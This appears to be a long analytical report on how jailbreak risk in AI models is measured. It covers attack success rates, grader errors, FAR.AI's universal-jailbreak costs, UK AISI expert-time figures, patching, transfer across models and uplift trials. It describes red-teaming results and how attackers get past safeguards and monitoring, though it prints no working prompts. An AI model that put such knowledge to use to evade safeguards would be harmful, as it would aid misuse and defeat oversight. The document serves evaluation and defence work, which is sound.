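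The trained classifier also ranked the language attacks first, with 94 successes, but it counted zero successes for another attack where the StrongREJECT grader counted 56. These results don't fit a simple division into lenient and strict graders. The graders may be using different criteria for success, or one or both may be making mistakes. Settling that would require answers that people had labelled independently, which the study didn't have.

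Grading errors accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do, so a grader that looks accurate on single answers can be badly wrong about the ASR. In the experiment that sent plain requests to Llama 2 100 times, the keyword rule gave an ASR of 100%, the classifier 80% and the StrongREJECT grader 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The keyword rule reached 100% because it needed only one of the 100 answers to each request to lack a refusal phrase, and some of the answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed answers, and those mistakes are independent, then with 50 answers per goal it will count about 39% of goals as achieved when none was.

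Errors that differ between models can create a difference in safety where none exists. Let *α* be the true success rate on a single attempt, *t* the share of true successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. On average the tester will report

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first model's answers, while *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the second's. Testers who check only a grader's overall accuracy would miss this distortion.

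Real results show similar distortions. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%. A company choosing the safer model would have picked Haiku based on the first grader and Sonnet based on the second.

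In their grading study, Nguyen and colleagues used small models and 50 requests, did not repeat the full experiment, and relied on their own unvalidated version of the StrongREJECT grader. A Qwen3 model also helped build or steer some of the attacks that it later graded. The study is good evidence that changing the grader can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom, but it doesn't show how often this happens in tests of frontier models, where testers may use better graders.

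### Harmless requests and watered-down ones

Even with perfect grading, an attack success rate is misleading if the test requests were never harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these included questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the 10 prompts about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. Many of the counted successes may have been the models correctly answering permissible questions.

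Many attacks rewrite the harmful request, and the rewrite can dilute it so much that even a full answer would not help anyone cause harm. A grader that checks only whether the model answered the rewritten prompt will still count that answer as a success.

Kramár and colleagues designed their definition of success to prevent this. They were testing monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In their automated attacks, an attempt succeeds only if it meets both of these conditions:

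1. The monitor does not flag the prompt.
2. A grading model judges the answer to be at least as harmful as a baseline answer. The baseline comes from a version of Gemini without safety training, which receives the original request before any rewriting.

If rewriting a request removes its harm, the answer will fall short of the baseline and the attempt counts as a failure. By this standard, single attempts succeeded 20% of the time at first, and 26% after the researchers improved the attacks with an automated search. The baseline stays tied to the original requests, so the increase can't come from the attacker switching to easier ones.

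The definition is much stricter than the keyword rule, and it may be too strict in some cases. A partial answer that gives an attacker the one missing step counts as a failed attack if the baseline answer is more harmful overall. The grading model can also make mistakes. Third parties also lack the baseline model, a version of Gemini that Google has not released. They could use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but a weaker model would set a lower bar. Even a successful attack, with an answer that matches the baseline, may give real attackers little that they lack.

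"Attack success rate" has more than one meaning even within this paper. For a collection of publicly known jailbreaks, Kramár and colleagues use it for the share of prompts that a monitor fails to flag. That measures one layer of the safeguards and leaves out how the model would have answered.

### Cisco's 88%

On July 27, 2026, the technology site The Next Web published *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). The full headline included the claim that success rates "hit 88%". Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Constantin wrote that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Most readers would assume that up to 88% of bioweapon queries had worked on these chatbots.

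The figure matches one in the report that Conley and Chang had published in May, but there 88.30% is the ASR for a single model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, across all categories of attack. These include murder, forest exploitation, branded content and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. In most categories, each model faced only five attacks. With five attacks, one model's bioweapons rate could only be a multiple of 20%, and a single lucky attempt would raise it by 20 points.

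The headline figure was also the highest in a very wide range. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest score, at 73.35%. Eight of the 15 models scored below 17%, including all five Claude models, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored lowest, at 7.89%. The Grok model behind the headline figure scored 43.47% with its reasoning mode on.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and other additions that a finished product may have. They also used the success labels from Cisco's earlier evaluation without rechecking them, and they caution against treating an ASR as a rate of actual harm. Their comparison of Grok with and without reasoning is still a good one, because the model and the test procedure stayed the same. But the 88.30% figure does not measure how likely a chatbot is to help with a biological weapon.

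Conley and Chang's main conclusion is that single-prompt tests miss much of the danger from persistent attackers. They compared attacks made in a single prompt with attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. Their conclusion is plausible because repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed.

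The Amazon models complicate this reading. Nova Lite's rate fell by almost 35 points, from about 64% on single prompts to 29% over several turns, and two related models fell by 26 and 34 points. If both tests had used the same goals and opening prompts, and had counted a conversation as a success if any turn succeeded, extra turns could have lowered the rate only by chance. So the tests must differ in something besides the number of turns, such as the prompts or the unit they count. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch. Each test on its own can still be useful for ranking the models, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much persistence helps an attacker.

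### Rates for current models

Several of the models in Cisco's study have since been replaced. Gray Swan's tracker covers newer ones, including some released in November 2026. It has separate benchmarks for attacks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. The benchmarks consist of single prompts and longer conversations, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. In early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

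These percentages are the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The gap between them and Cisco's 88% doesn't show that safety has improved, because the goals, attacks and models all differ. A determined attacker, who can try many times, may also have a much higher chance than 2.9%. If 2.9% is an average over many goals and the attempts are independent, the ASR after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.9% (attacks always succeed on a few goals and never on the rest) to 95% (all goals are equally hard).

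At rates this low, small grading errors also matter a lot. If a model's true rate is 1%, and the grader recognises 90% of real successes but counts 2% of failures as successes, the reported rate would be 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes. These error rates are made up for illustration, but a difference of one percentage point between two models is hard to interpret without knowing the grader's actual error rates.

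Gray Swan's competitions count each message from a participant as an attempt, so a conversation that leads to a break on the tenth message adds nine failures and one success. The tracker lists 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. In a November 2026 challenge, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In the same data, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) achieved at least one break, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. An average over all messages combines their attempts with those of participants who never succeeded, so it would fall if more unskilled people joined, even if the models were no safer against skilled ones.

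## Attacker effort and how widely a jailbreak works

Two models can have the same attack success rate but take very different amounts of effort to break. A prompt copied from a forum might work on one, while the other takes an expert a week. The rate also doesn't measure whether the attacker can reuse the technique on the next question or has to start again, which matters a lot if a harmful project needs many answers.

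Anthropic's draft severity scale scores the effort of finding a jailbreak separately from the effort of using a known one. Only one person has to do the search. If it costs $14,000 and 100 criminals share the result, that works out to $140 each, and anyone who later copies the technique from a public post pays nothing. Using the jailbreak can still be hard if every question needs skilled rewording, or risky if failed attempts draw attention to the account.

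Attackers spend money and time, need skill and risk a ban, and these are hard to convert into one another. An extremist with $10,000 may not know anyone who can do what a government expert does in seven hours. Even costs in money are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for jailbreaks in its new models. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is over $700,000 in total, while FAR.AI spent about $58 for each jailbreak it found in a competing model.

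### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The $58 figure comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), probably the most systematic attempt so far to estimate the cost of jailbreaking. In June and July 2026, they tested four flagship models and three predecessors. They assumed an attacker who pays for standard API access, owns FAR.AI's toolkit, and tries ready-made attacks without adapting them to the model's responses. They left out adaptive attacks because these cost too much to run at this scale, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

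The toolkit has 67 building blocks that combine in more than 100 million ways. Most of the blocks are adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them.

Timm and colleagues tested these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first screened each attack on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. They call an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

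| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, against 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. Expert-chosen and random attacks did best in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's combinations produced no more universal jailbreaks than the random ones.

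The results also differ by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, and the expert's attacks found none in Grok 4.5 either. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that obtained harmful information in every domain. The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

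The absence of biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks, because it may partly reflect grading errors. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grading by hand, it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11% in cyber. If those misses are spread evenly, a cyber jailbreak has to work on about 85% of requests to get the 75% score needed to pass, while a biology jailbreak that works on every request will score only 67% on average and usually fail. The 33% figure is based on just 60 real successes, though, and passing was possible in biology, since the expert's attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

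The zeros for Claude and GPT are probably not due to the grader missing successes. The team checked by hand 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same developers, and found no successes that the grader had missed.

### What the dollar figures include

Timm and colleagues got the $58 by dividing their spending on Grok 4.5 by the 63 jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of roughly $3,700. The figure covers fees for using the model, but not the labour of building the toolkit and writing the test requests, or any accounts a real attacker would lose to bans. The researchers say the costs are meaningful for comparing models but don't show what attackers without FAR.AI's tools would pay.

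An average is also a poor guide to what one attacker would spend, because the attacker can stop at the first success. Timm and colleagues therefore built a second estimate. In this version the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and runs the survivors on about 100 requests to be statistically confident that they are universal. The estimate is roughly

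$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per candidate} \times \text{candidates tried}$$

with a correction for near-duplicates. Ten variants of one trick count for less than ten different tricks, because an attacker who misses the trick misses all ten.

The choice of method changes the price a lot, and it also changes how the domains rank. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, the second estimate is $206, and an attacker who skips the quick screening would pay $954. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain by the simple average, but by the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded.

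The ranking of the models is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the main settings of their estimate, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is a little less certain, because it compares the simple average of $58 with a lower bound of about $14,200 from the second method. If the second method is used for both, the two strongest models cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain.

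Even the second estimate may be too high for many real attackers. Someone who wants answers to six particular questions has no reason to run 100 test requests to establish that a technique is universal.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort in expert time instead of money. For example, it compared two jailbreaks for biological misuse, one that took 10 minutes of expert time to develop and one that took seven hours. It expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

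The two figures appear to come from one search each, and search times depend partly on luck. If a search has a constant chance of success per minute, two single searches whose times differ by a factor of 42 are compatible with a true ratio of average times anywhere from about 1 to 1,600, at 95% confidence. The direction of the change is believable, particularly since the quick attack was already public and the slow one was new, but the popular "40 times harder" figure is much less certain.

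Later figures do not show a steady rise in the time needed to jailbreak a model. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in his December 2025 talk that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that his team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. OpenAI reports that AISI often developed universal cyber jailbreaks "within hours" for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July.

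Safeguards may have kept improving despite these figures. The seven-hour figure is for biology, which developers usually defend most heavily, while the two most recent ones are for cyber. OpenAI also notes that many of its outside testers accumulate knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, so an hour of their time probably achieves more now than it did in 2025. Expert time can also leave out a lot of machine time. In another test that The Star described, AISI's team used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model before it complied.

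### What finding nothing proves

Anthropic reports that thousands of hours of testing on Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. A standard formula gives a lower limit on the hours per success, which can't be calculated directly when there are no successes.

If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

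$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 failures. The rule also applies to time. If testers spent 3,000 hours (an assumed figure) on Fable 5 without success, and their chance of success per hour was constant, the average search would take at least 1,000 hours, far more than any of AISI's published times.

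FAR.AI's $14,200 floor for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol uses the same rule. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks means, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of the toolkit's combinations are universal jailbreaks. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result.

The floor is a lower limit on the average amount an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak, if one exists, though Timm and colleagues interpret it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who spends a tenth of the floor has about a 10% chance of finding one. The floor also depends more on the size of the test than on the particular model. The paper gives the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 as for every domain on Fable 5, and a larger test that found nothing would have produced a higher floor.

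The rule of three is unreliable when attempts are not independent, and creative attackers' attempts rarely are, because attackers read the same forums and try variations on the same ideas. The private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreak, which by the rule would put the success rate below 0.15% per submission. But if those submissions were 20 ideas, each tried 100 times, and each idea either works or doesn't, then the testers made only 20 independent attempts, and up to 14% of such ideas could work.

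Attackers can also learn from a failed attempt which layer blocked it, so the thousandth hour may be more productive than the first. And the formula holds only if future attempts resemble past ones, so failures with existing ideas don't limit how well a new idea might work. Thousands of hours without a success are good evidence that Fable 5 is hard to break with the methods those testers knew, which should rule out most casual attackers. They are much weaker evidence that it would withstand a well-funded team with a new approach.

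### Two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of this reasoning because a different team, AISI, did find universal jailbreaks. According to the OpenAI system card, published on July 9, AISI had found them in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to then. Some worked over long tasks that the model carries out by itself, such as discovering software flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of July 13, and none of its 1,500 attacks qualified as universal.

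The two results are compatible. AISI adapted its attacks to the model, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI also gave AISI the exact wording of its safety policy, the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. A real attacker would have none of this, so AISI's "hours" probably understate the effort an outsider would need. OpenAI had also worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI found by launch, so FAR.AI was attacking a system with those fixes in place.

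The same thing happened with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in it, but Digital Watch Observatory's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts had found one that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied.

Neither FAR.AI's test nor AISI's measured how much effort a skilled outsider with no inside access would need to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader might conclude from FAR.AI's result alone that it would cost at least $14,200, or from AISI's alone that anyone could do it in an afternoon. The actual effort lies somewhere between the two. Timm and colleagues describe passing their test as a minimum standard that does not guarantee security.

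### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unblock behaviour within the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour. It typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can do only a limited amount with them.

This is a reasonable general rule, but it depends on what the attacker lacks. If a team has only one problem left to solve, a narrow jailbreak that provides the answer is as useful as a universal one. An attacker can also collect several narrow jailbreaks and use a different one for each part of a project, although each one takes additional work to find.

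Testers also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of requests in one domain, so a jailbreak that works on 76% of explosives requests and nothing else counts as universal, while one that works on 70% of requests in all five domains does not. Most of the universal jailbreaks found by random search worked in a single domain, whereas the expert's more often covered three or more. OpenAI asked its private testing firms for attacks that worked on "multiple examples", then triaged the results on longer hacking tasks.

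The best attack from OpenAI's own automated search shows how much the definition of a universal jailbreak matters. OpenAI calls the attack universal and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model's abilities. With the safeguards of the time switched on, the success rate was 10.0%. That is far below FAR.AI's bar, but a criminal with a long list of targets could find it very useful to solve one hacking task in ten.

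### Projects that need many answers

Suppose a harmful project needs ten answers from the model, and a jailbreak works 70% of the time for each. If the attacker gets one attempt per answer and any failure ends the project, the chance of finishing is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. With a jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's 75% bar, the attacker would finish about 6% of the time.

Retries help enormously if failures are random, but not at all if the jailbreak always fails on the same 30% of questions.

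| Attempts allowed per answer | Chance of all ten answers if failures are random | Chance if the same questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 76% | 3% |
| 5 | 98% | 3% |

If failures are random and retries are unlimited, the attacker needs only about 14 attempts on average to get all ten answers. If a jailbreak always fails on the same questions, the attacker needs a second one that fails on different questions. Three jailbreaks that each work on 75% of questions would together get all ten answers about 85% of the time, if their failures are unrelated. Being able to combine jailbreaks is one reason to worry more about a model with 385 known universal jailbreaks than about a model with one, although many of the 385 are probably variations on the same tricks and fail on the same questions.

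Bans limit how often an attacker can retry. If failures are random and each has a 10% chance of triggering a ban that ends the project, the attacker finishes about 66% of the time. That falls to 14% if the chance of a ban is 50%, and back to 3% if every failure leads to a ban. The 3% figure therefore assumes extremely strict enforcement, or an attacker who gives up at the first refusal. An attacker who can easily open new accounts will finish more often than in any of these cases.

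In deciding what to block, OpenAI is less concerned about jailbreaks that work on individual tasks, because serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if every turn needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort "increases exponentially". That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning. At a 70% success rate per turn, a ten-turn task would then take about 115 jailbreak attempts on average, and a 20-turn task about 4,200. If the attacker can retry the blocked turn, the averages are about 14 and 29, so doubling the length of the task only doubles the number of attempts.

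When a block does end the task, the defender has a strong advantage on long tasks. In a 200-step hacking task, safeguards that independently catch only about 1% of steps would cut an 83% success rate to roughly the 10% that OpenAI measured. A jailbreak that disables monitoring for the whole session would avoid this decline, and the ones AISI found for long tasks may have worked this way.

### Moving to another model

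An attacker who fails on one model can try the same technique on another. Timm and colleagues found that some building blocks raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised them in some cases and had little effect or lowered them in others. The expert had not tailored the 500 attacks to any particular model, yet 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both. None carried over to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Techniques seem to transfer fairly well between weakly defended models, but a jailbreak of one is poor evidence that a well-defended model has the same weakness.

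An attacker may find it easier to switch models than to rework the request. FAR.AI stresses that a terrorist refused by one model can try another. When several models can do a task, the attacker only needs to break the easiest one, so stronger safeguards on the others add little protection. Open-weight models make this worse, since they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

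Attackers may not have to accept a weaker model to get weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that those scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much effort the developer put into its defences. But if only the very best models can do a task, the attacker has few to choose from, and a jailbreak of a well-defended one is worth much more.

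### How long a jailbreak lasts

Developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI's fixes cut the success rate of its best automated attack from 10% to zero. But there seem to be no public measurements of how long a typical technique keeps working before the developer notices it or after the first fix.

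Fixing one prompt is much easier than fixing the weakness behind it. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques they collected rather than copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of popular ones. The underlying ideas still worked on two of the four flagship models. AISI found new universal jailbreaks in each round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI was improving the system in response to AISI's reports. AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

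New versions of a model do not reliably fix old weaknesses. The expert's attacks found 10 universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none of them, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. OpenAI's models improved more clearly. OpenAI reported that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Part of that gain may come from training against the kinds of attack in the tests.

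Patching helps most when jailbreaks take a long time to find. Suppose a developer blocks every technique 24 hours after an attacker starts using it, and the attacker then searches for a new one. If each search takes 10 minutes, the attacker has a working jailbreak 99% of the time. The share is 77% if each search takes seven hours and 19% if it takes 100 hours. Fast patching therefore does little to protect a model that an expert can break in an afternoon, unless the developer also bans the attackers. Patching also doesn't help against jailbreaks that the developer never detects.

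Safeguards can also become looser. On August 7, 2026, about three weeks after FAR.AI's test, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the system now diverts about 85% fewer biology queries to a less capable model. The change targeted harmless questions and may not have made jailbreaks easier, but FAR.AI's failure to find a jailbreak in July is evidence about the older safeguards.

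## How much the elicited content helps an attacker

A jailbreak can be cheap to find and work on every request, and still give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Its contribution to harm depends on uplift, the difference it makes to an attacker's chance of completing a harmful task:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the jailbroken model}) - P(\text{success with the best alternative})$$

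An attacker's best alternative to a jailbreak, or baseline, might be a search engine, a textbook, another AI model, a helpful acquaintance, or the same model with its safeguards working. If the model answers a question for anyone who asks plainly, a jailbreak that gets the same answer provides no uplift, even if the model is far more useful than a library.

How shocking the output looks is a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker. Suppose an attacker has to complete all three stages of a harmful project. One jailbreak produces a full set of alarmingly detailed instructions that the attacker could probably have found anyway. Another produces only dull advice on why a process keeps failing, which could help more if that failure is what keeps the attacker from finishing a stage.

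| | Getting instructions | Getting materials | Making it work | Whole project | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 95% | 50% | 10% | 4.75% | |
| Shocking instructions | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0.25 points |
| Dull troubleshooting | 95% | 50% | 40% | 19% | 14.25 points |

In this invented case, the dull advice helps an attacker 57 times as much, but someone grading the two transcripts for harmfulness would probably rank it as the less harmful one.

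*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. The attacker's existing expertise, money, equipment and materials are rungs, and a model can add more. The harm becomes possible only when the ladder reaches a gate. A novice may gain many rungs from a model and still be far below the gate, while a well-equipped laboratory may need only one more.

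Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which can mislead readers who don't know the starting success rate. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) If 50% of people would succeed with only the internet, 82% would succeed with the model. If only one in 1,000 would succeed with the internet, about one in 200 would succeed with the model, a gain of less than half a percentage point.

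### Novices and experts

The same output can help one attacker a lot and another not at all, so developers set separate thresholds for different users. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report released with the model, Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make known chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that the model cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Fable 5's biology safeguards have to restrict access to the same abilities.

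It isn't obvious whether novices or experts gain more, because novices have more to learn but are worse at noticing when the model is wrong. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, told Anthropic that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that they might have this impression because people miss mistakes outside their own field. Later tests support the warning. Users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. With Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

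A jailbroken answer with one serious mistake may be useless to a beginner but valuable to a specialist who can quickly correct it. Anthropic's draft severity framework accounts for this by lowering the uplift score when a technique produces many outputs, only some of them work, and the attacker needs expertise to tell which.

The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Raising the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for each of 10,000 novices produces one extra success on average, the same as raising it by 10 points for each of 10 experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups. The Forum says it is an open question how to weigh a small gain for a whole population of novices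 against a large gain for one actor.

### Choosing the baseline

Developers often answer a jailbreak report by saying that the same material is available elsewhere. This shows that uplift is close to zero only if the other source is as good, the attacker can find and use it, and using it doesn't cost more or carry a greater risk of getting caught.

When an attacker has only a search engine, the main uncertainty is usually whether they can use the information available. The facts may all be public, but a beginner has to know what to search for, choose between pages that contradict each other, and fit the pieces together. A model does much of this work and also answers follow-up questions. Researchers can measure how much this helps by giving one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then comparing their results.

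Weaker AI models are a closer substitute, but the comparison has to use the same task. As with the Fable 5 report, matching one easy answer doesn't show that a weaker model could match a hard one. The weaker model may also have safeguards. If it answers only after a jailbreak, the attacker has to find that jailbreak too, and the model's developer may be watching for misuse.

Open-weight models make the strongest baseline because their developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. An attacker still needs suitable hardware, or the money to rent it, and the model has to be good enough for the task. When it is, a jailbreak of a guarded model adds little. Uplift can therefore fall while the public becomes less safe. If a new open-weight model matches a guarded one, a jailbreak of the guarded model no longer provides any uplift, because attackers can get the same dangerous help without it.

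Anthropic counts finding a software flaw as high-risk in its list of intended blocks only if other widely available models can't easily find the flaw. As those models improve, the same request can move from forbidden to permitted, and the same jailbreak would get a lower severity score.

### The objection that everyone can use this excuse

Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, and any one of the models, once jailbroken, raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 12%. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds no uplift, because the attacker could use either of the other two. Yet the three models together add 10 percentage points. If every company reasons this way, none has a reason to fix its model.

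The excuse can also hide an increase in risk that builds up over several releases. A company might release 10 models in a row that each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. If it compares each model only with what was available the month before, it will report a small uplift 10 times but never report the total increase of 10 points.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to take one model off the market should ask what attackers would do the next day. If they would switch to an equivalent model, the ban would achieve little. A government setting a rule for every developer should compare the models with a world that has none of them, because the rule changes what all developers offer. Anthropic's defence in June was a reasonable answer to the first kind of decision, but it would be a bad argument against common safety standards.

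The excuse that other models offer the same help has limits. The first company to reach a new capability can't use it. A rival's online service counts as an alternative only until the rival fixes its own weakness, whereas an open-weight model remains available permanently. A developer could also report uplift against two baselines, one with current models and one without any AI, which would make a gradual increase visible.

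Anthropic uses different baselines in different fields. Its cyber rules compare Fable 5 with other models, while the control groups in its biology and chemistry trials had only the internet. In August 2026, The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Anthropic had said Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", with capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A trial with an internet-only control group can support the claim of significant uplift, but Anthropic would also have to test other developers' models to establish that the capabilities are unavailable elsewhere.

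### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from trials in which some participants have a model and others don't. Early public studies, including ones from RAND and OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested whether people could plan or look things up in text. A much larger trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether they could do the physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used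 a harmless virus. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four people with models completed the three central tasks (5.2%), which was the trial's main measure, as did five people without models (6.6%). These figures show no uplift from the models, but with so few successes the estimate is very uncertain. A rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 9 percentage points in favour of the group without models to 6 points in favour of the group with them. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a gain as large as they had planned for, but weak evidence against a small one.

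Other measures point to a small gain. On the easiest of the three central tasks, growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

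The participants' experience helps explain why the gain was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that text can only describe. On a task that required choosing the right genetic fragments and chemicals, the models often gave wrong answers, and novices couldn't tell. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

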